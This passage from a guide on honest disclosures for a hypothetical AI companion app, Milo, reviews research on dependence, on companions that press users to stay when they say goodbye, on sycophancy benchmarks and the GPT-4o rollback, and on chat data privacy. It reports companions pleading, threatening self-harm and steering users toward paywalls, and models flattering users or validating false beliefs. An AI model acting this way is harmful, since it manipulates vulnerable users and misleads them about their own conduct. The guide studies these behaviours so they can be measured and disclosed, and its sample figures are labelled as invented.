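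People's reasons for using AI predicted more. Those who reported stronger motives of any kind, whether social, practical or to escape from stress, scored higher on problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. Part of that result may come from overlapping questions, because the questionnaire about problematic use also covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety, and participants answered both sets of questions in the same survey.

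This doesn't fully agree with Fang and colleagues' finding that personal conversations were associated with less dependence. The most likely reason for the difference is that their participants were following instructions. Answering a researcher's prompt about gratitude is quite different from opening an app late at night because nothing else helps.

To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers need to vary the amount of use at random. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2026) in which investing in an AI relationship drew time and energy away from human ones, but only for some groups of people. A builder could run its own test by giving a random half of consenting users a nightly time limit and comparing the two halves some months later. Until someone does this for a product like Milo, the builder should say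 that heavy use and dependence often occur together and that nobody knows how far one causes the other.

### What users gain

An honest statement about dependence must acknowledge why people use these products. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments, some by De Freitas's own team, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. It seems to have helped mainly because people felt heard. The relief returned each day over a week of use but did not build up.

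Another experiment in the review found that texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than using a chatbot did, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. In a six-week trial, college students who used a wellness companion reported better well-being and a stronger connection to their university than students without it. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said without prompting that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports shouldn't be dismissed, but nobody can know what would have happened to those 30 students without the app, so a builder shouldn't advertise Replika or any other product as preventing suicide on this evidence.

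Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, help explain why people can value a companion and remain lonely. They sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it mostly as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People in the closer groups felt much more cared for by the AI, but the groups differed little in general loneliness. Because participants were surveyed only once, the study can't show what effect the AI had. The results do suggest that builders shouldn't treat "feels cared for" and "less lonely" as the same claim.

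### How products hold on to users

A dependent user has trouble leaving, and some products make leaving harder. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then signed off.

In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-play in which the character grabbed the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never pressured the user to stay. The audit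 cannot show whether the builders of the other apps intended these replies, since a model may produce them by imitating dramatic fiction. But Flourish's result suggests that a companion app doesn't have to produce them.

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study, say goodbye and receive either a plain farewell or one of five kinds of appeal. On average, people stayed 16 seconds after a plain farewell, 98 seconds when the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing (d = 1.02, a large effect), and 42 seconds when it pleaded, "I exist solely for you, remember?" (d = 0.38). The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement is less dramatic than it sounds, because people who got a plain farewell hardly stayed at all.

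People stayed out of curiosity when the companion hinted at a secret. Some of the extra messages came from annoyance, and many people were being polite. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, so a builder who uses them may lose customers.

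Participants talked only briefly with a chatbot that was new to them, and nobody measured dependence. The effect could be larger for someone who has talked to the same character for a year. De Freitas's explanation is that a pleading companion makes the user feel responsible for it, so leaving means both giving up comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. Guilt did not explain longer stays in the experiment, but people have little reason to feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier. No experiment has yet tested De Freitas's prediction that the effect grows with attachment.

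Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Many described a companion that ended nearly every message with a question. One participant told his companion that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. When another tried to end her relationship with a character on Character.AI, the character threatened to kill itself.

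A third participant said that her companion would start arguments and block her. She would use up her free messages for the day winning him back, and then had to pay for more. Emotional pressure of this kind can lead directly to revenue, whether or not anyone at the company planned it.

Chen and Hiniker's interviews with 16 people can show that these things happen and how they feel to users, but not how often they happen. They recruited partly through Reddit and Discord and contacted some people who had already posted about their relationships. Participants chose which messages to share, and their companions came from more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Milo's builder shouldn't take a rate from this study or assume that Milo behaves the same way. It should treat each story as a reason to check its own product, for example by searching for arguments that end at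 a paywall.

### When a companion changes or disappears

In early 2023, Replika's owner removed the app's erotic role-play feature, and many users felt that their companion had become someone else. De Freitas describes research comparing Reddit posts from before and after the change. Users expressed more sadness and described worse mental health afterward, and some wrote that their companion's personality was completely gone. The researchers found a similar but weaker reaction in 2025, when OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5. OpenAI restored an older model, GPT-4o, for paying users within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

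Posts on Reddit overrepresent people who are upset enough to write. But the same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing various things. Users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, including favourite apps and game characters. They expected to mourn only a pet more. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on the closure of another app, Soulmate, in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

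Young people may react similarly. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers, though no one's age was confirmed. The posts described comfort and a safe place to practise relationships, but also distress at outages and updates. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief. This is one reason to doubt that reminding users that Milo is an AI would protect those who are already attached.

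A builder can be much more definite about this risk than about dependence in general. It knows without a trial that it may retrain the model, change the rules on sexual content or close the app, because those are its own decisions. It can say how much notice it will give, whether users can keep their chats and what happens to a character if the company is sold. If it can't guarantee notice, for instance because it depends on a model that another company may withdraw, it should say that too.

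### What a builder can truthfully say

"Addictive" is too strong a word for this risk. Most people in these studies scored low on dependence and problematic use, and in the Princeton trial more people returned to the word games than to the companion. The word also suggests a medical finding that no one has made. The builder can say that some users find it hard to stop using the chatbot and some come to need it to cope.

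The warning "Use responsibly" is too weak because it could apply to almost any product and doesn't describe irresponsible use. It also puts the whole burden on the user, even if the builder has designed the app to interrupt when she tries to say goodbye.

Builders should be careful when naming who is at risk of dependence. The evidence is most direct for heavy daily use, followed by using AI mainly to manage feelings. In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues also found more dependence among people who had used companion apps before, trusted the chatbot more or saw it as a friend. However, trust and friendship might as easily be results of dependence as causes. Guingrich and Graziano found no greater social impact on people with poorer mental health and more loneliness, but the chatbot group included only 31 such people.

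Fang and colleagues and Suh and colleagues both found slightly more dependence or problematic use among older participants, although public concern centres on the young. Neither study included children, and Suh and colleagues had only three participants aged 18 to 25. A builder therefore has no basis for telling adults that dependence is only a problem for teenagers, or for telling parents that teenagers are safe.

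The warning signs for users can come from the questionnaires. The useful ones describe losing control over use or giving up other parts of life, such as failing to cut down, hiding how much one uses the app, losing sleep or dropping plans. Affection for the character doesn't belong on the list, because many contented users will learn to ignore a warning that treats it as a symptom.

Finally, the builder should name the features that keep people in the app and say how it profits from them. To check whether the companion appeals to users to stay when they say goodbye, the builder can repeat the audit that De Freitas and colleagues ran, preferably with long-standing characters as well as new ones. If none of 200 test goodbyes draws an appeal, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so the builder should write "we found none in 200 tests" rather than "Milo never does this". Removing a manipulative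 feature is better than disclosing it, and some states will soon require limits on such features for minors.

### A poor statement and a better one

Here is a poor statement for Milo:

> Milo can be addictive, so please use responsibly, especially if you are vulnerable. Milo is no substitute for real relationships, but he'll always be here when you need him.

A better one might read as follows, with invented test results and terms:

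> Some people come to need Milo to cope. This is more common among people who chat for a long time each day or who use AI mainly to manage their feelings, but researchers don't know how much the chatting causes it. Talking to an AI companion can ease loneliness for a while. We have not tested whether Milo has a lasting effect. If you lose sleep or cancel plans to chat, try to cut down and can't, or feel distressed when the app is down, that is worth taking seriously, and we suggest telling someone you trust. Milo sends messages to bring you back, which you can turn off in Settings. In May we tested 200 goodbyes, and Milo pressed the user to stay in 12 of them. We earn more when you keep your subscription. We may change Milo's personality or close the app. If we do, we will give you 60 days' notice and a copy of your chats.

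The better statement replaces "addictive" with a description of what happens to some people, and makes clear that the cause is uncertain. Ruth can compare herself with that description. She may not think of herself as "vulnerable", a word people tend to apply to others, but she knows whether she chats for two hours a night and whether she does it to calm down.

The new version replaces "Use responsibly" with a list of signs she can notice and what she can do about them. Two of the signs, the skipped plans and the bad night when the app went down, have already happened to her. The new version also drops the line about "real relationships" because it gives her no information about Milo and may sound like a scolding. It instead states the benefit she can reasonably expect, without promising that it will last.

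The poor statement doesn't mention the builder. From the better one, Ruth learns that her evening messages are meant to bring her back, that she can stop them and that the builder earns money if she stays. The figure of 12 in 200 helps her recognise an appeal. It also gives journalists and regulators something to check, and the builder a reason to lower the number before the next test.

The last difference is the most important for someone already attached. "He'll always be here" is a promise the builder can't keep, and it appears in the statement that should prepare her for a loss. The better version tells her that Milo may change or end, and what she will get if that happens. It stays honest only if the builder also stops Milo from telling her, "I'm not going anywhere."

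## Measuring and stating sycophancy

Researchers use several tests of whether a chatbot like Milo sides with users who are in the wrong. The tests don't all measure the same behaviour as sycophancy, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

### False facts and flattering judgments

Early studies of sycophancy mostly tested whether a model would go along with a user's factual error, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues study what they call social sycophancy, which is affirming the user's actions, point of view or self-image. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it has flattered her by disagreeing with her, and a test that looked only for agreement would miss this.

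Social sycophancy matters more in emotional support because people go there for judgments about their own behavior. When Ruth asks Milo whether she is right to cut off her sister, she can't look up the answer. Milo has only her side of the story, and the sister, who would also be hurt, isn't there to object. Ruth would probably discover sooner or later that she had the wrong capital for France, but if she never calls her sister, she may never learn that Milo's advice was bad. She may not even notice that it was one-sided, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

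Comforting someone is not in itself sycophantic, so a builder should score sympathy for a user's feelings separately from approval of what she did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Users soon complained of constant flattery. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), they said the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

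OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

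OpenAI had tested the update before release, and most of the results looked good. The small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured sycophancy.

OpenAI's second explanation is a fairly good limitation disclosure in one respect, which is its specificity. OpenAI said that the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and someone who had asked ChatGPT about a quarrel that weekend could recognise this behaviour. But the explanation came a week after the release, too late for anyone who had already acted on the advice. OpenAI also didn't state how often the model behaved this way, and it had not proactively announced the update.

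OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised to explain known limitations when announcing updates, even small updates. A builder can do this only if it measures the limitations before each release.

### How researchers measure social sycophancy

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, or standard test, based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image people try to protect in front of others. The benchmark measures four behaviours. Validation means telling users that their feelings or views are right. Indirectness means hedging instead of giving clear guidance. Framing means accepting the user's description of the situation without question, for example by assuming that the user's sister forgot something on purpose. Moral sycophancy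 means siding with whoever is asking.

For the first three, the researchers compare a model with people who answered the same questions. They give each reply a 1 if it shows the behaviour and a 0 if it doesn't, then subtract the human average from the model's average. On 3,027 requests for advice, the eleven models they tested validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for humans, which gives a score of 50 percentage points. The models were indirect in 84% of replies (humans 21%) and accepted the user's framing in 88% (humans 60%).

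The test of moral sycophancy uses Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole forum, where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which readers had cleared the writer and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. They then asked each model for a one-word verdict on each version. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the quarrels. Even a model with unusual morals should still favour one side, so this test depends less than the others on whether Reddit's readers judged well. It is imperfect because clearing both parties is also the only verdict available to a model that finds neither at fault.

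Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran parts of ELEPHANT on four newer chatbots in April and May 2026. They used 1,000 posts whose writers Reddit readers had found at fault, and 1,000 pairs of opposing stories. They sent each prompt through both the consumer website and the API, which lets developers send text to the model from their own software. Each cell in the table shows the API rate followed by the website rate, with no human average subtracted from either.

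| Chatbot | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96%, 96% | 75%, 92% | 63%, 93% | 20%, 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82%, 93% | 33%, 64% | 45%, 60% | 22%, 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74%, 89% | 39%, 61% | 63%, 59% | 11%, 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89%, 90% | 40%, 46% | 62%, 63% | 82%, 43% |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were mostly more sycophantic on their websites than through the API, but DeepSeek was far less likely to clear both sides on its website than through the API. Klem and Peters could not tell what caused the differences, but consumer products often add hidden instructions, safety filters and memory to the underlying model. Milo's builder may well buy its model through an API and add its own persona, in which case neither the website results nor the API results apply to Milo.

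The first three columns are also less exact than they look, because GPT-4o judged the replies. Two people checked 100 of them, and one found framing sycophancy in 31% and the other in 36%, while GPT-4o found it in 53%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Across the three behaviours, kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.34 between GPT-4o and each person, and from 0.36 to 0.62 between the two people. ELEPHANT's own check found much closer agreement, with a kappa of at least 0.65 between GPT-4o and the majority view of three expert annotators, who had discussed their disagreements in a practice round. Builders that use an AI judge should therefore check it against trained people, using replies from their own product. The last column doesn't have this problem, because the chatbots gave their verdicts directly.

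Sycophancy tests measure different behaviours. Anthropic, which makes Claude, scores its models from 1 to 10 on unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, where lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, each over roughly 4,000 automated investigations. That suggests a small improvement, but readers can't tell from a score of 1.60 how often the model would wrongly tell a user that they were right. Rankings can also reverse between tests. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which mainly tests agreement with factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. "Low sycophancy" therefore means very little in a disclosure unless the builder says which behaviour it tested and how.

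### What a single conversation can do

Cheng and colleagues measured how often eleven models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

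The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

The paper's summary says that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. A builder that quotes the figure should say "49 percentage points" and add that companies have since replaced the models it describes.

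The researchers then ran three experiments on 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit readers had found the writer at fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to take the participant's side or not to. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products did.

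After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, 25% higher than the other group. They were less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by half a point, or 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where ratings of being in the right were 43% and 62% higher and willingness to repair the relationship was 21% and 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those in the sycophantic groups apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

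People nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. OpenAI faced the same conflict, because the harmful behaviour also improved the ratings.

Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a human made them trust it less but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgment. Whether the tone was warm or machine-like did not change that effect either. Telling Ruth that Milo is an AI is therefore unlikely to protect her from being swayed by its opinion of her sister.

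These experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from critical replies making people humbler rather than sycophantic replies making them more stubborn. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, compared with a neutral one, did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This somewhat supports the idea that criticism made people humbler, although the study measured slightly different outcomes. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval, which would shrink the measured difference between a sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one. The experiments do establish that it matters whether a chatbot endorses or challenges a user who is in the wrong. They measured feelings and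 intentions immediately afterwards, so they can't show how many friendships ended because of a chatbot's endorsement.

### What happens over three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues studied how sycophancy affects people's relationships in five studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. They used GPT-4o throughout and varied its instructions. Because the model tends to agree by default, they added a second step that removed any remaining approval from the neutral chatbot's replies.

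In the first three studies, which were short, people said they wanted emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from those close to them than from AI (d = 0.77 and 0.64). But when they discussed a real problem with a chatbot, the sycophantic one provided more of both than the neutral one did (d = 0.54 and 0.73), while its practical advice was no more useful. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take slightly more effort (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Ruth, for example, might not ring the friend who knows her sister.

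In the fourth study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those given a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, mostly about situations where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's (d = 0.19).

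People who used the sycophantic chatbot also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). This effect is small. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so the chatbot seems to have changed how people felt about that time without reducing it. This is probably because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

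Several feared effects did not appear. Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group felt no less understood by others, were no less open to being wrong and did not rate themselves further above the average person. The groups did not differ in emotional well-being, although people felt better straight after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral one. The effects were no stronger in people with weaker social networks, so a builder shouldn't tell users that only isolated people need to worry. The researchers classed satisfaction as an exploratory measure before they began, so the satisfaction result is less certain than one from a planned main test. It also compares sycophantic AI with neutral AI, so it is not evidence that people would be more satisfied without a chatbot.

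In the fifth study, described earlier, 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three styles. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A "be honest with me" setting would therefore be worth offering, but many of the people it could help won't turn it on.

A builder can say, based on this evidence, that a chatbot that takes users' sides can make users surer that they are right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. The builder can also say that one three-week study found slightly lower satisfaction with other people. The claim that "sycophantic AI destroys relationships" would go far beyond what these studies measured.

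### Warmth as a design choice

Companion builders want their characters to sound warm, but training a model for warmth can make sycophancy worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to reply more warmly and compared each with its original. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes matter, and the gap was especially large when users expressed vulnerability. The warm versions were also 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to a summary of the study (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026).

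Most models will answer that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, but a warm model in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) called coughing "an interesting response" and went along with the idea. Ibrahim (2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggests a parallel with people, who soften hard truths and tell white lies to preserve relationships. A model that learns to write like a caring friend may also learn to do this.

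This is compatible with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a warm tone made no difference. They kept the verdict the same and changed only its tone, while the *Nature* study changed the training and examined what the models then said. Together, the results suggest that a warm "you were right" sways people no more than a cold one, but that training for warmth can make a model give that verdict more often. The second point is partly an inference, because the *Nature* study tested agreement with false claims, not approval of how someone had behaved in a quarrel.

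Milo's builder chose to make Milo warm, so it can disclose how much more often Milo agrees with false claims as a result. It should ask the model the same questions before and after the warmth training. With invented numbers, the statement might be: "We trained Milo to sound warm. Afterwards it agreed with false claims in 40 of 200 tests, up from 18 before." Giving both counts is better than saying that agreement "more than doubled", which would also be true of a rise from 1 test to 3. The builder might also find that training on kind but candid replies keeps most of the warmth without the extra agreement, which would leave it less to disclose.

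### A worked example

Suppose the builder wants to know how often Milo endorses users who are in the wrong. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The builder collects 400 first-person accounts of quarrels. Five people who don't work for the company read each one, and the builder keeps only accounts where at least four of them find the storyteller in the wrong. Newly written accounts, or quarrels that users have agreed to share, are better than copied Reddit posts, since the model may have seen those posts and the readers' verdicts in training. Testers then type each account into the ordinary Milo app in a fresh conversation. Two trained raters, who don't know which version of Milo they are reading, mark whether each reply endorses what the storyteller did. A third settles disagreements.

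Milo endorses the user in 188 of the 400 accounts, or 47%. A different set of 400 accounts would have given a slightly different result. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n the number of accounts. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53/400), or about 0.049, so the result is 47% plus or minus about 5 points. Running every account three times would show how much Milo's answers vary, but the builder shouldn't count the 1,200 replies as 1,200 separate accounts and claim a margin of 3 points. The margin covers only chance differences in which accounts were sampled, and doesn't account for biased raters or for accounts that don't resemble what Milo's users write.

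The builder must also decide how to treat evasive replies. Suppose 60 of the 400 replies neither endorse nor criticise the user. If the builder leaves them out, as Cheng and colleagues did when calculating endorsement rates, the result becomes 188 out of 340, or 55%. Either method is defensible, but the builder must say which it used and keep to it. Otherwise it could lower the published rate just by switching methods.

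A low rate of endorsing storytellers who were in the wrong isn't enough, because a chatbot that blamed the user for everything would score 0%. The builder therefore needs a second set of accounts in which the judges found the storyteller in the right. Suppose Milo endorses 94% of those. It does distinguish between the two sets, but it is much better at supporting people who are right than at challenging people who are wrong.

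### One sentence for users and one for auditors

For users, the builder can turn the result into this:

> In our tests, Milo took the user's side in about half of the quarrels where independent readers thought the user was in the wrong.

"About half" is accurate enough, since the true rate probably lies between 42% and 52% and Ruth doesn't need more precision. The phrase "where independent readers thought the user was in the wrong" is necessary because without it, she might think that Milo takes her side in half of all quarrels, when the real figure is much higher.

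Milo's agreement also doesn't mean that she is probably wrong. Suppose she is wrong in a quarter of her quarrels. Out of 100 quarrels, Milo would endorse her in about 12 of the 25 where she is wrong and about 70 of the 75 where she is right. She would therefore be right in about 86% of the quarrels where Milo endorsed her, compared with 75% of all her quarrels. Milo's approval is weak evidence that she is right, and a builder with room for a second sentence could tell users, "Milo agreeing with you doesn't tell you much about whether you're right." Even a clear statement may not be enough. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a similar warning lowered trust in a chatbot without reliably weakening its effect on users' judgments.

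An auditor needs enough detail to repeat the test:

> Milo 4.2 was tested on 12 November 2026 and endorsed the user's conduct in 188 of 400 accounts (47%; 95% confidence interval 42% to 52%). In all 400 accounts, at least four of five outside judges had found the user in the wrong. The test used the consumer app in English, with the standard persona and an empty memory, and counted evasive replies as non-endorsements.

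Along with this sentence, the builder should give auditors the accounts, the instructions to raters, and the result for users who were in the right. It should withhold some accounts from the team that trains Milo, because a team that sees them all can train it to pass the test without making it more candid in general.

The test accounts had an empty memory, which limits what this result shows. OpenAI reported that memory had in some cases made sycophancy worse, and Ruth has told Milo about her sister many times. A second test, using accounts with memory built up over several conversations, would better match how she uses the app.

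### When to measure again

The 47% figure applies to one combination of model, instructions and persona. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides of a quarrel in 20% of cases through the API and 45% on the website, although both were nominally the same model. A builder that rewrites Milo's persona to be "more supportive" could see a change just as large without changing the model. The change could also be in the opposite direction, as it was for DeepSeek, so the builder can't adjust the old figure by guesswork.

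The model can change at short notice too. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default while Klem and Peters were collecting data, so they had to reconfigure their software to select GPT-5.3 for the rest of the study. The GPT-4o update reached everyone in two days. A builder that rents its model from another company should ask for a fixed version and notice of changes. If it can't get them, it should rerun the test regularly, perhaps monthly, as well as after every change of its own.

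A small change between tests may be due to chance. Suppose the next version of Milo endorses the user in 41% of a new set of 400 accounts, a drop of 6 points. The margin of error on the difference between two such tests is about 7 points, so the builder can't yet claim an improvement. Using the same accounts for both versions usually narrows that margin, because the builder can then count how many verdicts changed in each direction. New York's ban on sycophancy towards minors sets no threshold, which gives builders there another reason to keep dated results for every version. A builder that releases a new version before testing it should leave the old figure up only with its date and version number, and say that it hasn't yet tested the new version.

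## Stating what happens to users' conversations

Milo's builder can learn what happens to users' messages by tracing one through its own systems, whereas it has to run experiments to learn how often Milo flatters people. Suppose Ruth types, "I stopped taking my antidepressants in March. Nobody knows, not even my sister." Several companies may soon hold a copy of that message, and Ruth is unlikely to learn this unless she reads a long privacy policy closely.

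### Storage, memory and review

The builder's servers save the message with Ruth's account details, the time and usually her IP address, which can reveal roughly where she is. Companies often write that they keep data "as long as necessary", which could mean a month or twenty years, so Ruth needs to be told the actual period. Many companies also state that chats are encrypted. Encryption protects the text from someone who intercepts it or steals a disk, but the builder normally holds the key, because the message has to be decrypted before the model can answer it. If its staff can still open the chats, a builder that advertises encryption should say so.

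Milo's memory feature may then save a note such as "Ruth stopped her antidepressants in March" and insert it into later conversations. Ruth typed this once, but the software may process it hundreds of times. She should know that the notes exist, where to see them, and whether deleting the original chat also deletes them. Policies written before a product had memory may not mention the notes.

Software also scans the message. The state companion laws require builders to detect suicidal users, so a builder that complies can't truthfully say that nothing monitors chats. A sentence about stopping antidepressants might well trigger an alert, and a person might then read the conversation. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when users seem to be planning to harm others, it sends their chats to human reviewers, who may refer them to the police. Policies tend to cover all this with a phrase like "to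 keep our services safe". Builders should tell users what leads a person to read a chat, whether that person is an employee or a contractor, and whether the company might call the police or an ambulance.

### Training, advertising and suppliers

A builder may use Ruth's message to train a model. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King and colleagues (2025) found from the privacy policies of six large American developers that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions, as Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. A model can memorise parts of its training text, and other people can sometimes extract them. Deleting a chat afterwards doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it. The phrase "to improve our services" may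 cover training. An honest statement includes the default setting, how to change it, and whether the change affects messages users have already sent.

Advertisers may learn private things about users without seeing their messages. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had promised privacy and then shared users' email addresses and answers to health questions with Facebook, Snapchat and others. A companion app can also share private information if it contains an advertising company's tracking code, which can report that a user opened a mental health feature at one in the morning. The app's maker could truthfully say "We never sell your chats" and still mislead users into thinking that this information stays private.

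If the builder rents its model, each message also goes to the model's supplier, along with the notes from memory. Other firms may host the database, turn speech into text or run the customer-support system. A policy will usually call them all "service providers". Ruth should know which outside company runs the model and how long it keeps her messages, but she doesn't need the whole list of providers.

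### Legal demands, breaches and deletion

Police can get a warrant for Ruth's chats. If she sued her employer for causing her depression, the employer's lawyers could ask her to hand over her own copy. Most policies mention that the company will comply with the law, but they don't explain that a court can override a user's decision to delete chats. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright suit. The duty to keep new chats ended that September.

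A basic security mistake can expose users' conversations. In October 2025, the news site Cybernews reported that the maker of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server accessible without a password. The server exposed more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from about 400,000 users. The records contained no names, but they did include IP addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match with data from other leaks. A builder can't predict its next breach, but it can disclose past ones and explain how it would notify users, which is more useful to them than a general assurance that it takes security seriously. It can also store less text, so that a breach exposes less.

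Users care a great deal about being able to delete what they have shared. For *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited 87 chatbot apps, identified nine privacy and security controls, and then surveyed 354 American adults who turned to chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant imagined four new chatbots, each with one of these controls, and rated how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot. The options to delete conversations or a whole account raised willingness most. They did better than opting out of training or keeping all processing on the user's own device, partly because participants struggled to understand those two. Many also doubted that the controls would work as described.

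The study measured what people said about imagined products, so it can't show how much more they would actually confide. But Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving people more control over their data led them to reveal riskier things. A delete button may encourage Ruth to type the sentence. If the button only hides the chat from her screen, or leaves copies in backups and with the model's supplier, she has taken that risk in the false belief that she could erase what she wrote. The builder should state how long each copy is kept and what the button can't delete.

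### Therapy is confidential and Milo isn't

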